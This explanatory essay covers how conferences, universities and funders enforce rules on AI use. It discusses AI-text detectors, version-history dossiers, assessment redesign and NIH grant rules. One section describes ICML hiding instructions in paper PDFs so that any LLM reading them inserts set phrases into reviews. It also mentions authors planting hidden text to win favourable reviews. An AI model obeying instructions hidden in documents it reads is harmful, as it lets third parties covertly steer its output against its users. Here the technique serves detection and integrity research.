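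The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many authors broke the rule, even if the detector's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 200 of the 969 did, that Pangram caught all of them, and that it wrongly flagged 2% of the other 769. It would flag about 215 papers, 15 of them (7%) wrongly. If only 20 authors had broken the rule, it would flag about 39 papers, 19 of them (nearly half) wrongly.

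### A flag for words in a dispute about ideas

In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica (2026) argues that outside education, people usually care more about who controlled the ideas than about who wrote the words. She distinguishes three types of author: Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing, Type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI, and Type C authors have their own ideas but get an AI to write them up.

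Pangram flags nearly all papers by types B and C, and almost none by type A. The probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is therefore roughly:

share of type B ÷ (share of type B + share of type C)

If 40% of authors are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, the probability that a flagged paper is unacceptable is 40 ÷ 60, or two-thirds. Jessica then supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one. On that assumption, organisers should reject a flagged paper only if the probability is above two-thirds, so this case is exactly at the threshold. If type C rises to 25% and type A falls to 35%, the probability falls to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

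Jessica made up these percentages, but in her model, eliminating false positives on human text would barely help. Pangram already seems to distinguish type A from the rest well, but it can't distinguish B from C, because both submit AI-written text. A detector would also miss people like Elif, who get ideas from an AI but write the paper themselves. Jessica leaves them out because she thinks they are much rarer.

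The NeurIPS chairs partly avoided this problem by making a rule about text. Their rule forbids what type C authors do, so rejecting a type C paper isn't a false positive under it. Critics can object to the rule, but that is different from saying the detector was wrong.

### The complaint and the chairs' defence

One rejected author publicly challenged the detector's accuracy and its use in a Reddit thread titled "NeurIPS used uncalibrated AI detector for desk rejections". According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the author argued that the potential for false positives made Pangram an unreliable basis for desk rejections. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so about 75% of the passages it gives a 75% chance of being AI text should be AI text. Pangram has to be checked on papers like these to be sure that its threshold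 means the same thing here as in its earlier tests. The chairs did this, but the papers they knew to be human-written predated ChatGPT, and their test of permitted AI use was very small.

The author also ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, but acknowledged that this didn't necessarily mean AI had written them. The scores are embarrassing but hard to interpret, since they could reflect detector errors, permitted editing or AI writing. All of them are below 80%, so papers with these scores would not have been rejected if their authors had declared some AI use. But a paper scoring 69% whose authors truthfully declared no AI use would have been rejected without appeal.

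That possibility points to a problem with how the chairs treated declarations. Their only reason to doubt a declaration of no AI use was Pangram's high score, yet they counted the declaration against the authors by lowering the threshold from 80% to 50%. If Pangram was wrong, authors who honestly declared no AI use were worse off for doing so. The chairs' approach is not entirely circular, because a declaration of no AI use rules out permitted copy-editing as an innocent explanation for the score. That leaves a false declaration or a detector error, and a false declaration is much more likely if errors are very rare. The argument therefore also depends on the detector's unmeasured error rate.

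The chairs made a similar assumption when they lowered the threshold for people with another desk-rejected paper. Two flagged papers by the same person are stronger evidence than one only if the detector's errors are unrelated. If the detector mistakes someone's style for AI writing, it may well flag both papers wrongly, and a co-author who had nothing to do with the other paper could also have the shared paper rejected.

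The chairs' main defence was that submitting AI text leaves reviewers to do the checking. They accepted that an author could use AI only to rephrase human ideas and could check every line. But reviewers can't tell such an author from a careless one, and AI text can sound slick while departing from what its author meant. The chairs thought it unfair to give the whole research community extra work so that the rule could draw finer distinctions, especially since they saw little benefit in having AI write an argumentative paper. They also considered authors' declarations insufficient, given how many papers appeared to break the rule.

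Other organisers have been more cautious about detectors. ICML stressed in March that it did not use generic AI-text detectors to catch reviewers, as Agarwal and colleagues reported, and ICLR used them only to decide which papers and reviews needed a closer look. In June, Jessica thought the case for rejecting flagged papers depended on unknown numbers, but later in 2026, after seeing many apparently AI-generated reviews at ICLR, she urged conferences to desk-reject papers that Pangram flags as mostly AI-written. She thought authors who wouldn't show that a person stood behind the work weren't entitled to several reviewers' time. She had also warned that relying on detectors could make authors spend effort avoiding AI-sounding phrases, which wouldn't improve their research.

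The appeals could have provided the best evidence about Pangram's mistakes, but the chairs announced their decisions before any of the 123 authors had responded, so the chairs' figures don't include the outcome. The appeals also couldn't reveal errors among the 178 papers that weren't eligible for one. And an appeal couldn't distinguish an author who wrote every word but kept no drafts from one who had let an AI write the paper, because neither could prove they wrote it.

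## Evidence about how the work was done

The NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories because a detector's score couldn't establish how some authors had written their papers. Version histories, chat logs, dated notes and an AI tool's usage logs are all process evidence, meaning records of how someone produced a piece of work. Someone with only the finished text can judge only whether it reads like an LLM's writing, but process evidence can show specific events, such as an author pasting in 600 words at once on the night of the deadline.

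But authors normally control such records and may not have kept them. In 2026, ICML avoided this problem by creating evidence that didn't depend on reviewers' cooperation.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML used planted instructions to enforce Policy A, its total ban on LLMs in reviewing. A planted instruction is text hidden in a document that leads an AI reading it to leave a recognisable phrase in its answer. The organisers worked in four steps:

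1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. A person reading the PDF wouldn't normally see it.
3. They searched each submitted review for its paper's two phrases.
4. A person examined every match, in case the reviewer had simply noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

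The organisers checked the finished review for the two phrases, not for its style. If a review contains both, the PDF almost certainly went through an LLM, however human the review sounds.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The most successful version used a hidden instruction to begin the review with a made-up citation, and about 98.6% of the generated reviews included it. ICML tested newer models shortly before its submission deadline, and most of them followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

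### The odds of a false accusation

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains this many possible pairs:

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

The chance that the organisers drew any particular pair for a paper was therefore less than one in ten billion. But a human-written review could contain several of the dictionary's phrases by coincidence, and so several pairs. Suppose that each review contains eight phrases, which make 28 pairs. ICML had about 53,000 reviews under Policy A, so the chance of falsely flagging at least one of them would be roughly:

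53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

The result is about 1 in 10,000. The number of phrases, eight, is invented, but the result matches the figure that ICML's organisers reported for the whole conference. By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 of 53,000 human-written reviews.

The random draw also protects people whose writing resembles an LLM's. Rao and colleagues point out that a test based on a habit of LLM writing can have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag the same person every time, because that person shares the habit. Sounding like an LLM doesn't make someone more likely to match a randomly chosen phrase. They also ran their test on more than 38,000 ICLR reviews from 2021 and 2024 for which no instructions had been planted. When set to limit the chance of even one error, the test flagged none of them.

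NeurIPS later planted instructions too, to catch reviewers who uploaded confidential papers to chatbots, but it may not have had the same protection against chance matches. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the planted phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. A match on such an ordinary phrase would be much weaker evidence of chatbot use than a match at ICML. NeurIPS wouldn't discuss the details, so it may have had other safeguards.

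### What ICML caught and what it missed

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the reviews under Policy A. It deleted the flagged reviews, and area chairs had to look for replacements. ICML had flagged more than half of the reviews by 51 of these reviewers, so it removed them from its pool and deleted all their reviews. It also desk-rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reciprocal reviewers.

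The organisers knew they would miss many violations. The hidden text was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so reviewers could learn about it and work around it. A reviewer might also edit the phrases out, or the LLM might not follow the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues thought the method might catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", such as giving an LLM the PDF and copying its answer straight into the review form.

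An anonymous survey in July gives a rough idea of how many rule-breakers ICML missed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) excluded anyone ICML had already caught. It found that 165 of the 732 respondents who had reviewed under Policy A (22.5%) admitted using an LLM, which the policy banned. About 11,000 people reviewed under Policy A, so if the respondents were typical, around 2,400 uncaught reviewers broke the ban, and ICML caught fewer than one in five offenders. The share caught could be even lower, since some offenders presumably didn't answer the survey or didn't admit using an LLM.

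Kim and colleagues also ran the Pangram detector on a sample of reviews. Among those by reviewers who had asked for the ban and got it, Pangram rated only 59% as human-written. It may have rated some of the rest differently because the reviewers used grammar checkers, which were tolerated under Policy A, or because it made mistakes.

The ban still seems to have reduced LLM use, even though many reviewers broke it and ICML enforced it against only a fraction of them. Kim and colleagues looked at reviewers who had been willing to follow either policy and whom ICML then assigned to one at random. Pangram rated 48% of their reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy.

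### The comparison of the two policies

Kim and colleagues switched 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, as were average scores, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs also rated them slightly higher, but the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared randomly assigned reviewers of the same paper.

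Even so, LLMs may affect reviewers' judgement. The experiment compared reviewers who were given different rules on LLM use, and many in both groups used LLMs. Pangram's figures suggest that the ban changed the behaviour of only about 13 reviewers in 100. If using an LLM shifted those reviewers' scores by half a point, the average would move by 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07 points, which is about the smallest effect the comparison of reviewers could rule out. The policies may have changed LLM use by more than Pangram's figures suggest, since some uses leave no mark on the wording. In that case, the largest effect of LLM use consistent with the result would be less than half a point.

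The results also show little about whether anyone can enforce the finer distinction in Policy B, which allowed AI help with understanding and polishing but not with judgement. ICML's test flagged 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under this policy, or nearly 1,000. That was more than under the ban, but the organisers took no action. The two phrases might have entered a review during permitted polishing, so a flag didn't prove a breach.

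In the survey, 36.5% of Policy B reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy didn't mention another common use, checking whether the paper was technically correct (41%). ICML showed that it could catch careless violations of a total ban, but it never tried to enforce the distinction between help and judgement.

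Some respondents suggested that conferences provide their own LLM and log how reviewers use it. The logs would record what reviewers asked the LLM, which is what Policy B regulates. But Kim and colleagues note that providing one wouldn't stop reviewers from using a different LLM.

### Rejecting a paper for one author's review

ICML rejected the 497 papers without considering their quality. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, breaking the LLM policy counts as neglect, and ICML can reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers "regardless of the merit". The organisers described applying a narrower penalty, rejecting a paper if its designated reciprocal reviewer was caught breaking the policy.

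There is a reasonable case for this. According to Agarwal and colleagues, nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A, and Kim and colleagues report that a reminder of the policy appeared on every paper a reviewer was assigned. Authors also owe the conference reviews in return for the ones they receive, and a paper's authors choose who will do this work for them. Milder penalties might not deter anyone, and an overworked volunteer, for example, could be relieved to be removed from the reviewer pool.

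But the penalty also fell on people who did nothing wrong. A doctoral student could lose a place at the conference because a co-author in another country pasted someone else's paper into a chatbot. The student had no realistic way to prevent this, since ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. The penalty was the same however serious the violation was, so an author could lose as much over one flagged review as over six.

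Suspending the offender from submitting for a year or two would be better targeted, and some survey respondents proposed multi-year bans. Future co-authors would lose a collaborator, but they would know about the suspension before starting work. If a conference punishes whole groups of authors, it should have evidence as strong as ICML's. It would be much harder to defend rejecting a student's paper because a detector flagged the style of a co-author's review.

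Other critics objected to the hidden text itself. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. When he converted one paper from PDF to Word, he saw a hidden instruction and initially rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted it. The mistake was understandable because some authors do hide text to get favourable reviews, and ICML can reject all of an author's submissions for it. He withdrew his objection to the paper after finding hidden text in a second one. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may not have asked.

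The machine learning researcher Ben Recht called ICML's whole operation a farce. In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), he predicted that reviewers would check for hidden text the following year, and argued that making reviewing more burdensome pushes people towards LLMs. The survey partly supports him. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, and several respondents thought the method was already obsolete. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Both may be right, since researchers can support a method even if it only works for a year.

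### The dossier NeurIPS required

NeurIPS had no planted phrases to look for in its position papers, because the authors had written them on their own computers. The chairs instead asked the 123 groups of authors with borderline scores to prove that they had complied. They wanted a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, in which the authors had to identify three checkpoints:

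- a version from before any AI use, showing that they had developed the substance themselves
- the version immediately after the AI's most substantial edits
- the paper as submitted

The authors also had to compare these versions, show that the AI's edits added no new substance, and use their own later edits to prove they had checked its work.

Suppose that Grace has written a position paper arguing that conferences should pay reviewers. She asks an LLM to tighten her draft and then corrects the result. Her comparison might include these passages:

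| Before AI | After AI | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Four sentences on what payment would cost | Two sentences with the same figures | Same as after AI |
| "Payment might reduce delays." | "Payment will reduce delays." | "Payment might reduce delays." |
| Nothing about bias | "Payment would also reduce bias, since conferences could dismiss unfair reviewers." | Same as after AI |

The first change only affects the wording. In the second, the LLM made a claim stronger than Grace intended, but her correction is good evidence that she read its edits carefully. Her appeal fails because of the third change, where the LLM contributed a new argument and she kept it. If she had deleted the sentence containing that argument, the submitted paper would contain only her own ideas, but she would still fail a literal reading of the test, which is whether the AI's edits introduced anything new.

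The finished paper couldn't have shown any of this. But the dossier doesn't quite test compliance with the NeurIPS rule, which allowed only copy-editing and similar help. An author who had an LLM rewrite every sentence would have broken the rule, but could still show that the LLM had added no new substance. The chairs had chosen a rule about wording partly to avoid arguing about ideas, yet they asked for evidence about ideas when the detector's result was uncertain.

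The dossier would also miss someone like Elif, who could have typed in the chatbot's objection before the first checkpoint. NeurIPS didn't ask for chat logs, and even if it had, nobody could be sure that an author had handed over every conversation. A cheat could also construct a misleading history, though this takes more work than making a false declaration.

### Privacy, effort and the burden of proof

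A full version history may embarrass co-authors by exposing abandoned arguments, blunt comments about other researchers and which co-author did hardly any work. Those who wrote the comments may not have expected an organiser to read them. NeurIPS could have reduced this embarrassment by asking for three dated copies instead of the whole history, but separate copies are easier to fake.

Dossiers also take considerable effort. If each one took the authors six hours to prepare and the chairs one hour to assess, 123 papers would require 738 hours from the authors and about 25 hours from each of the five chairs and assistant chairs. If all 969 submissions needed a dossier, each of the five would spend over 190 hours assessing them. Organisers therefore need some way to choose whom to ask, and NeurIPS used the detector Pangram. Authors with the right records can use a dossier to correct a detector's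 mistake, but they still have to prepare one because of that mistake.

The chairs thought that authors should carry the burden of proof, and only authors have access to the evidence. Employers similarly make staff keep receipts, but staff know this before they spend the money. The NeurIPS policy didn't tell authors to keep drafts. Even with a full history, an author who had never used AI would have no "post-AI" checkpoint and would have to rely on the chairs accepting other evidence, which they said they might do.

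ICML's organisers took on the burden of proof and missed most of the offenders. NeurIPS shifted that burden to authors, so it could reject papers even when it couldn't prove they had broken the rule, but it risked rejecting some that had followed it. Telling authors in advance to keep their drafts would make this much fairer. The NeurIPS chairs expect such records to become standard, and many online editors already save them automatically.

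## Supervised assessment and percentage caps in universities

Universities can supervise students in person as they work. Conference organisers can't do this with authors, so NeurIPS had to ask for version histories afterwards. But supervision is expensive, and many universities have instead told students how much AI help each assignment allows. In a "traffic light" system, for example, red means no AI, amber limited use and green unrestricted use.

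Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue in *Talk is cheap* that such rules create an "enforcement illusion". They distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which only give students instructions they can ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself and so don't rely on students' cooperation. Telling students not to use AI on a take-home essay is a discursive change, while having them write the essay under supervision is a structural one.

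### Traffic lights without cameras

*We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (Carrigan, 2026) sets out the three problems that Corbin and colleagues see in discursive rules. Students may not know what "limited use" means in their subject, because a large university has to word its categories loosely enough to fit every discipline. Even students who understand the rules have strong incentives to break them, and the university has no real way to check who complied.

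Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025) reports that the three researchers compared the system to real traffic lights with no cameras or highway patrols. Students who obey a red light may get lower marks than classmates who ignore it. Corbin also doubted that students would read the instructions, since "no one reads boring admin".

The argument relies partly on the claim that no reliable detector exists, and that claim has become less convincing as the best detectors have improved. A good detector could help a university enforce a red light, but it would help much less with an amber light that allows polishing, as ICML's Policy B does.

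Corbin and colleagues suggest supervising essay writing, asking unpredictable questions in oral assessments, or having tutors sign off lab work as it happens. More generally, they want universities to assess how students work as well as what they hand in, and to design tasks that build on earlier ones. Linking tasks probably helps only if students have to do at least one of them under supervision, since a chatbot can build on its own earlier essay.

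Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, likes these ideas but doubts that they work outside small classes where teachers know their students. With a large cohort, staff have to follow students' progress through digital platforms, so they again have to trust what students upload.

He also thinks the paper is too dismissive of clear rules. Many students want to learn and follow the rules, so telling them the rules helps. Clear expectations also make it easier to discuss AI openly and to run fairer misconduct procedures. ICML's ban on LLMs in reviewing is some evidence for his view, since it seems to have reduced their use despite weak enforcement. But clear rules can't guarantee that any particular student did the work.

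### How Sydney divided its assessments

The University of Sydney has stopped trying to limit AI in unsupervised work. Its "two-lane approach" divides assessments into secure and open. Secure assessments, which include exams, oral assessments and demonstrations of practical skills, take place in person under supervision. Open assessments are unsupervised, and students may use any relevant tool, including generative AI.

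At the University of Sydney, teachers may allow, restrict or ban AI in secure assessments but may not restrict or ban it in open ones, according to slides from the university. Bridgeman and Liu (2025), in *Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let's teach them how*, describe this as having "banned the banning of AI". Because open assessments don't limit AI use, Sydney doesn't have to define what counts as substantive assistance in unsupervised work.

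The University of Sydney made its system "deliberately binary", according to its *TL;DR*, because it wants students both to prove what they can do and to learn to work with current technology. Each of the two lanes serves one of these aims. Students still write ordinary essays, but for practice and feedback. If a course needs to verify the skills an essay develops, the university requires a secure format such as an oral exam.

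Sydney announced the policy in November 2024. From the first semester of 2025, students could use AI in assignments unless their teacher opted out, and the two lanes followed in the second semester (University of Sydney, 2024). Staff then had to reclassify existing assessments, and the university scheduled another round for courses starting in the first semester of 2026. The slides list 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment, with a timeline for redesigning assessments that runs to 2026.

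Corbin and colleagues warn that when a university reclassifies an essay as open, it must also rethink what the task asks of students, or it will keep the illusion under a new name. If an open essay still counts heavily towards a degree, a student who delegated it to AI gets credit for skills they may not have. Sydney tries to avoid this by using secure assessments to verify learning mainly at the level of the whole degree, and open ones to support learning within each course.

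### TEQSA's advice on detection

The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), Australia's higher education regulator, commissioned advice along similar lines. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, conclude that detecting AI use "with certainty" is "all but impossible". Since Australian universities must ensure that graduates have demonstrated what their course is supposed to teach, the advice gives them three options:

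- allow AI within set limits
- design tasks in which AI use makes no difference to whether students demonstrate what they have learned
- supervise students directly

The first option comes with a warning that, "in most instances", allowing any AI use effectively allows students to use it for the entire task. This is a strong argument against allowing AI use only up to a certain point in unsupervised work. Once a student may ask a chatbot for an outline, a teacher who finds signs of AI use can't easily prove that the student asked for more.

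The point about certainty is weaker, because universities don't need certainty to discipline students in other kinds of cases. But a detector can't show whether a student learned anything, which is what the regulator has to care about. Sydney's system and TEQSA's advice aren't independent support for Corbin's paper, because Dawson and Liu helped write both the paper and the advice, and Liu helped develop the system.

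The advice describes three ways to organise secure assessments. A university can put at least one in every course and require students to pass it, plan them across the whole degree, or combine the two. Securing every course is quicker to introduce and easier to explain to employers, but it depends on dozens of teachers each running a secure task well. Planning across the degree needs fewer secure tasks but more coordination, and it suits medicine better than a degree in which students choose most of their courses.

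Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 students each take 24 courses. A 15-minute oral in every course would take this much examining time:

1,000 × 24 × 0.25 hours = 6,000 hours

If the university examined each student at only six points in the degree, it would need 1,500 hours. That is much less time, but a student could then take several courses in a row without anyone checking their unaided work.

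TEQSA did not make the advice binding, but it can still put pressure on universities. In July 2025, TEQSA's *TAFE Talks* (2025) announced that, when registering institutions and accrediting their courses, the regulator would increasingly consider how they manage AI risk. In late November 2026, the Australian government introduced a bill that would widen TEQSA's powers and raise its fines. *TEQSA reform legislation* (Norton, 2026) reports that the bill is not yet law and that a Senate inquiry is taking submissions until 15 January.

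England's regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), moved in the same direction that month by urging universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams, as Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported. The OfS and Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, had consulted more than 300 students and staff on the issue. According to McVitty's summary in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026), one conclusion was that relying on detectors is "a dead-end strategy". McVitty agrees that universities are responsible for their standards, but points out that most are trying to redesign assessment without a roadmap or much money.

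### What supervised assessment leaves out

Exams test what someone can do in a few hours with few resources. They suit some skills, such as solving standard mathematics problems, much better than others, such as carrying out a research project. Lodge and colleagues warn that relying too much on exams may make it hard to assess complex abilities. They also note that students who only ever work without AI may be poorly prepared for professions that use it.

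Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that pushing for a return to in-person assessment would be the worst possible response to AI. Her objection applies most strongly to written exams. The OfS would also accept presentations, performances and practical assessments, which can test a wider range of skills but usually take more staff time per student.

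Disabled students may lose more than others from AI-free tasks. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that some disabled students were using AI for cognitive support that they said their universities didn't provide. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the OfS and Advance HE, also report in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that AI tools help some disabled students and some whose first language isn't English. They want every assessment to be accessible, but this is difficult if students under supervision can't use the tool that makes the work accessible to them. Sydney's rules allow for a solution, because examiners can permit AI in a secure assessment and control how students use it.

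Supervision also gets harder as devices get smaller. In September 2026, after a case in New Zealand, an assessment expert warned that wearable AI had dealt a "death blow" to traditional exams, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). A student wearing AI glasses in an exam can again ignore the instructions unless someone checks the glasses. A structural change such as a supervised exam therefore limits AI use only while supervisors can see what students are using. Sydney already lists online oral exams as a vulnerable format.

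### Percentage caps on Chinese theses

Some Chinese universities have tried to limit AI text directly. They run each thesis through a detector that estimates the percentage of AI-generated content, and they set a maximum percentage. The table combines figures from Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?*, a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on the class of 2026, with earlier figures from CGTN (2025) and China Daily.

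| University | Maximum score for undergraduate theses |
|---|---|
| Sichuan University | 15% in science, engineering and medicine; 20% in the humanities |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 20% (2025) |
| Tianjin University of Science and Technology | 40% (2024 and 2025) |
| Guangxi Normal University | 40% |
| Hebei University of Engineering | 40% |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 40% |
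| Nanjing Tech University | Each college sets its own |

A thesis that scores 30% would pass at Guangxi Normal and fail at Sichuan. The penalties differ too. CCTV reports that a thesis over the limit can't go forward to anonymous review and the oral defence. At Tianjin, going over 40% led to a warning and compulsory corrections, according to Global Times.

Tianjin's deputy director of academic affairs said the cap lets students use AI for basic help while keeping the core work their own. But a percentage can't distinguish basic help from core work. In a thesis of 20,000 characters, a 15% cap would allow 3,000 characters of AI text, which could include the entire conclusion. Li Yuanze, a student in Beijing, explains all his ideas in everyday language himself, but gets a high AI score because he has an LLM turn them into academic prose. Fudan University avoids this problem by banning AI from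 particular tasks, including research design, data collection and writing the thesis, though it then has to find out which tasks a student used AI for.

Students complain mainly that the software is wrong. Its providers include CNKI, which runs a large academic database; Wanfang; and VIP, whose plagiarism checker was the most widely used for these checks in an earlier Sixth Tone survey of universities. Rest of World reported that all three warn on their websites that results may contain errors. Universities have still used the results to decide whether students can proceed towards graduation.

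Hu and Zhang (2026) interviewed dozens of students for *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, an article in the financial news outlet Yicai. The students said that detectors often flagged abstracts, English translations and even heartfelt acknowledgements. Yicai then had the chatbot DeepSeek write an entire article about the chip industry and ran it through several detectors, one of which rated it 0% AI-generated.

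These reports don't give an error rate, and students whose theses passed easily had less reason to complain. Detectors such as Pangram have done far better in tests, so some of the trouble probably comes from poor software.

The caps were intended to protect students' own thinking, but they have also made some students' writing worse and discouraged revision. Some students removed technical terms or restructured paragraphs to lower their score, and told Yicai that this made their theses harder to read. Others paid for rewriting services, one of which changed "semiconductor" to "0.5 conductor". A law graduate said that supervisors rarely suggested substantial changes to a final draft, because even a small revision could push the score over the limit.

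Li Xin, an academic affairs official at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, said the university took the detectors' limited accuracy into account when it set its limit at 40%. If a thesis exceeds the limit, experts read it and question the student before deciding. Other experts told CCTV that universities should relax their limits and never rely on the score alone, and that the government should quickly set technical standards for detectors. In June 2026, Yicai found that many universities still used limits of 20% to 40% for undergraduates and stricter ones for postgraduates.

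### Disputed scores and the burden of proof

A dispute over an AI-detection score can end without anyone establishing what the student did, as happened with Ge Jiayi's thesis. She told CCTV that she had used AI to find and add some theoretical material, but that the abstract, project plan and creative core were her own. VIP's detector gave the thesis a score of 56% and rated the project plan, which she had worked out with her team, as 97% AI-generated, including the timetable. She then had an AI rewrite the thesis to lower the score, which fell to 0%. The rewritten version presumably contained more AI wording than the original.

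At a leading university in central China, a detector also flagged a postgraduate's detailed descriptions of experiments that the student had conducted alone. Lab records might have settled the matter, but the student revised and retested the thesis until it passed, which cost 780 yuan (about $110). Both accounts come from the students themselves, who may have left out some AI use. In both accounts, nobody at the university examined the evidence.

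In England and Wales, the OIA, the independent body that reviews student complaints, puts the burden of proof on a university that wants to penalise a student. The university should identify which parts of the work look AI-generated and why, and weigh a detector's result against a range of other evidence. It may also hold a viva, an oral examination, to test whether the student understands the work. A cap reverses this burden, since a high score counts against students until they lower it.

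### Asking people to explain their work

An oral examination is a much better test of understanding than of authorship. Farah, who couldn't explain her agent's choice of method, would probably fail one, while Elif, who understood her chatbot's objection, would pass. But an honest, nervous student may forget why they made a choice three months earlier, so an examiner who treats a poor answer as proof of cheating will get some cases wrong.

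This evidence seems increasingly useful, because Wonkhe's research found students submitting work they couldn't fully explain. A doctoral researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) is developing VivaBuddy, an "AI viva" that questions students about their own writing. UTS's *Coauthorship Integrity* describes it as a way for students to check that they haven't outsourced too much thinking. A tool like this could be cheap enough for large classes, but students using it alone at home could have another chatbot answer the questions.

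One computer science research group at Columbia University relies on its members to question each other. Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* expects them to use AI agents for coding, but has two main rules for communicating about research:

- A person must write the first draft of everything, from papers to Slack messages, though AI may help with things like diagrams.
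- Anyone presenting work must be able to answer a reasonable first follow-up question from a labmate without consulting their AI assistant.

The head of the group gives practical reasons for the first rule. Writing helps people work out what they think, and a draft that starts with AI text tends to stay too close to it even after heavy editing. Writing can also expose mistakes. If a student writes out the mathematics and then sees that AI-written code does something different, they may have found a bug. If an AI had derived the mathematics from the code, the two would match and nobody would notice the bug.

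The second rule requires members to know what a cooperative colleague would want to ask about, but not every detail of their code, such as when Python frees memory. New students get time to learn what colleagues would ask. Suppose an agent reports that it found and fixed a bug, and a student wants to tell the group that the bug didn't matter. A labmate might ask how the bug affected earlier results, so a student who doesn't know has to find out before making the claim.

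In Corbin's terms, the rule about first drafts is discursive, because the policy includes no way to check who wrote a draft. The follow-up rule is closer to a structural change, since colleagues can test it in any meeting, but it doesn't limit how much of the work AI does. It also depends on those colleagues knowing the research well enough to ask a good question.

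## Misconduct rules and application limits at funders

NIH's 2025 notice banned applications that AI has "substantially developed" and capped each investigator at six applications per year. NIH can enforce the cap by counting applications, but to enforce the ban it has to work out what AI contributed to each one. A funder usually has only the written application to go on, whereas a labmate can test someone's understanding with a follow-up question.

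### What "substantially developed by AI" covers

Under the policy, NIH won't treat an application as the applicants' original ideas if AI substantially developed the whole application or if it contains "sections substantially developed by AI". Nearly all of this wording is open to interpretation.

NIH sets no threshold for "substantially." It accepts AI help "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances" but doesn't list them. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), a short explanation for applicants, adds only that limited AI use can reduce their administrative burden. In May 2026, NIH and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) suggested that researchers could use AI to edit or polish text where other policies allow it. So an applicant who, like Clara, had an LLM cut twelve sentences to four is probably safe.

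As in Wiley's disclosure rule, "developed" could refer to writing or to thinking. NIH's stated reason is about thinking, since it expects research teams to propose original ideas. But the only enforcement tool it mentions is software that detects AI-generated content. Such software might flag David, whose ideas were his own, and would miss Elif, who took hers from a chatbot, even though her case is closer to what NIH objects to.

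The word "sections" makes the rule stricter, because a single section developed by AI is enough to break it. If an applicant has an LLM draft a routine part of the application, such as the description of laboratory space and equipment, AI has developed a section even though it contributed no ideas. NIH would presumably tolerate this because it saves administrative effort, but the notice doesn't exempt it.

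The penalties are also loosely worded. NIH may cut off funding or refer a case to ORI if it discovers "the detection of AI" after making an award, and this wording omits "substantially". Read literally, it would cover an application in which AI polished a single paragraph, though NIH probably didn't intend that. NIH corrected the notice three weeks after it appeared in the Federal Register, but fixed only two web addresses.

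Universities have had to interpret these rules for their staff. research@BSPH's *AI in Grant Writing*, a research office's advice page, points out that NIH hasn't published comprehensive guidance on using AI to write grants, and recommends caution. The certificate that UCSF investigators must sign relies on the same undefined term.

### Has NIH enforced the AI clause?

There appears to be no public case of NIH refusing an application or ending a grant under the AI clause. This is weak evidence that it never has, because NIH could refuse an application without announcing it. In May 2026, NIH and ORI said they had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools that affected research integrity, but they gave no numbers.

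Applicants may have benefited from AI before the rule took effect. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential applications, funded and unfunded, from two large US research universities for projects due to start between 2023 and 2025. Applications with high estimated AI involvement (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those with low involvement (the 25th), after controlling for the investigator, the field and the amount requested. Applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF) showed no significant association between AI involvement and funding.

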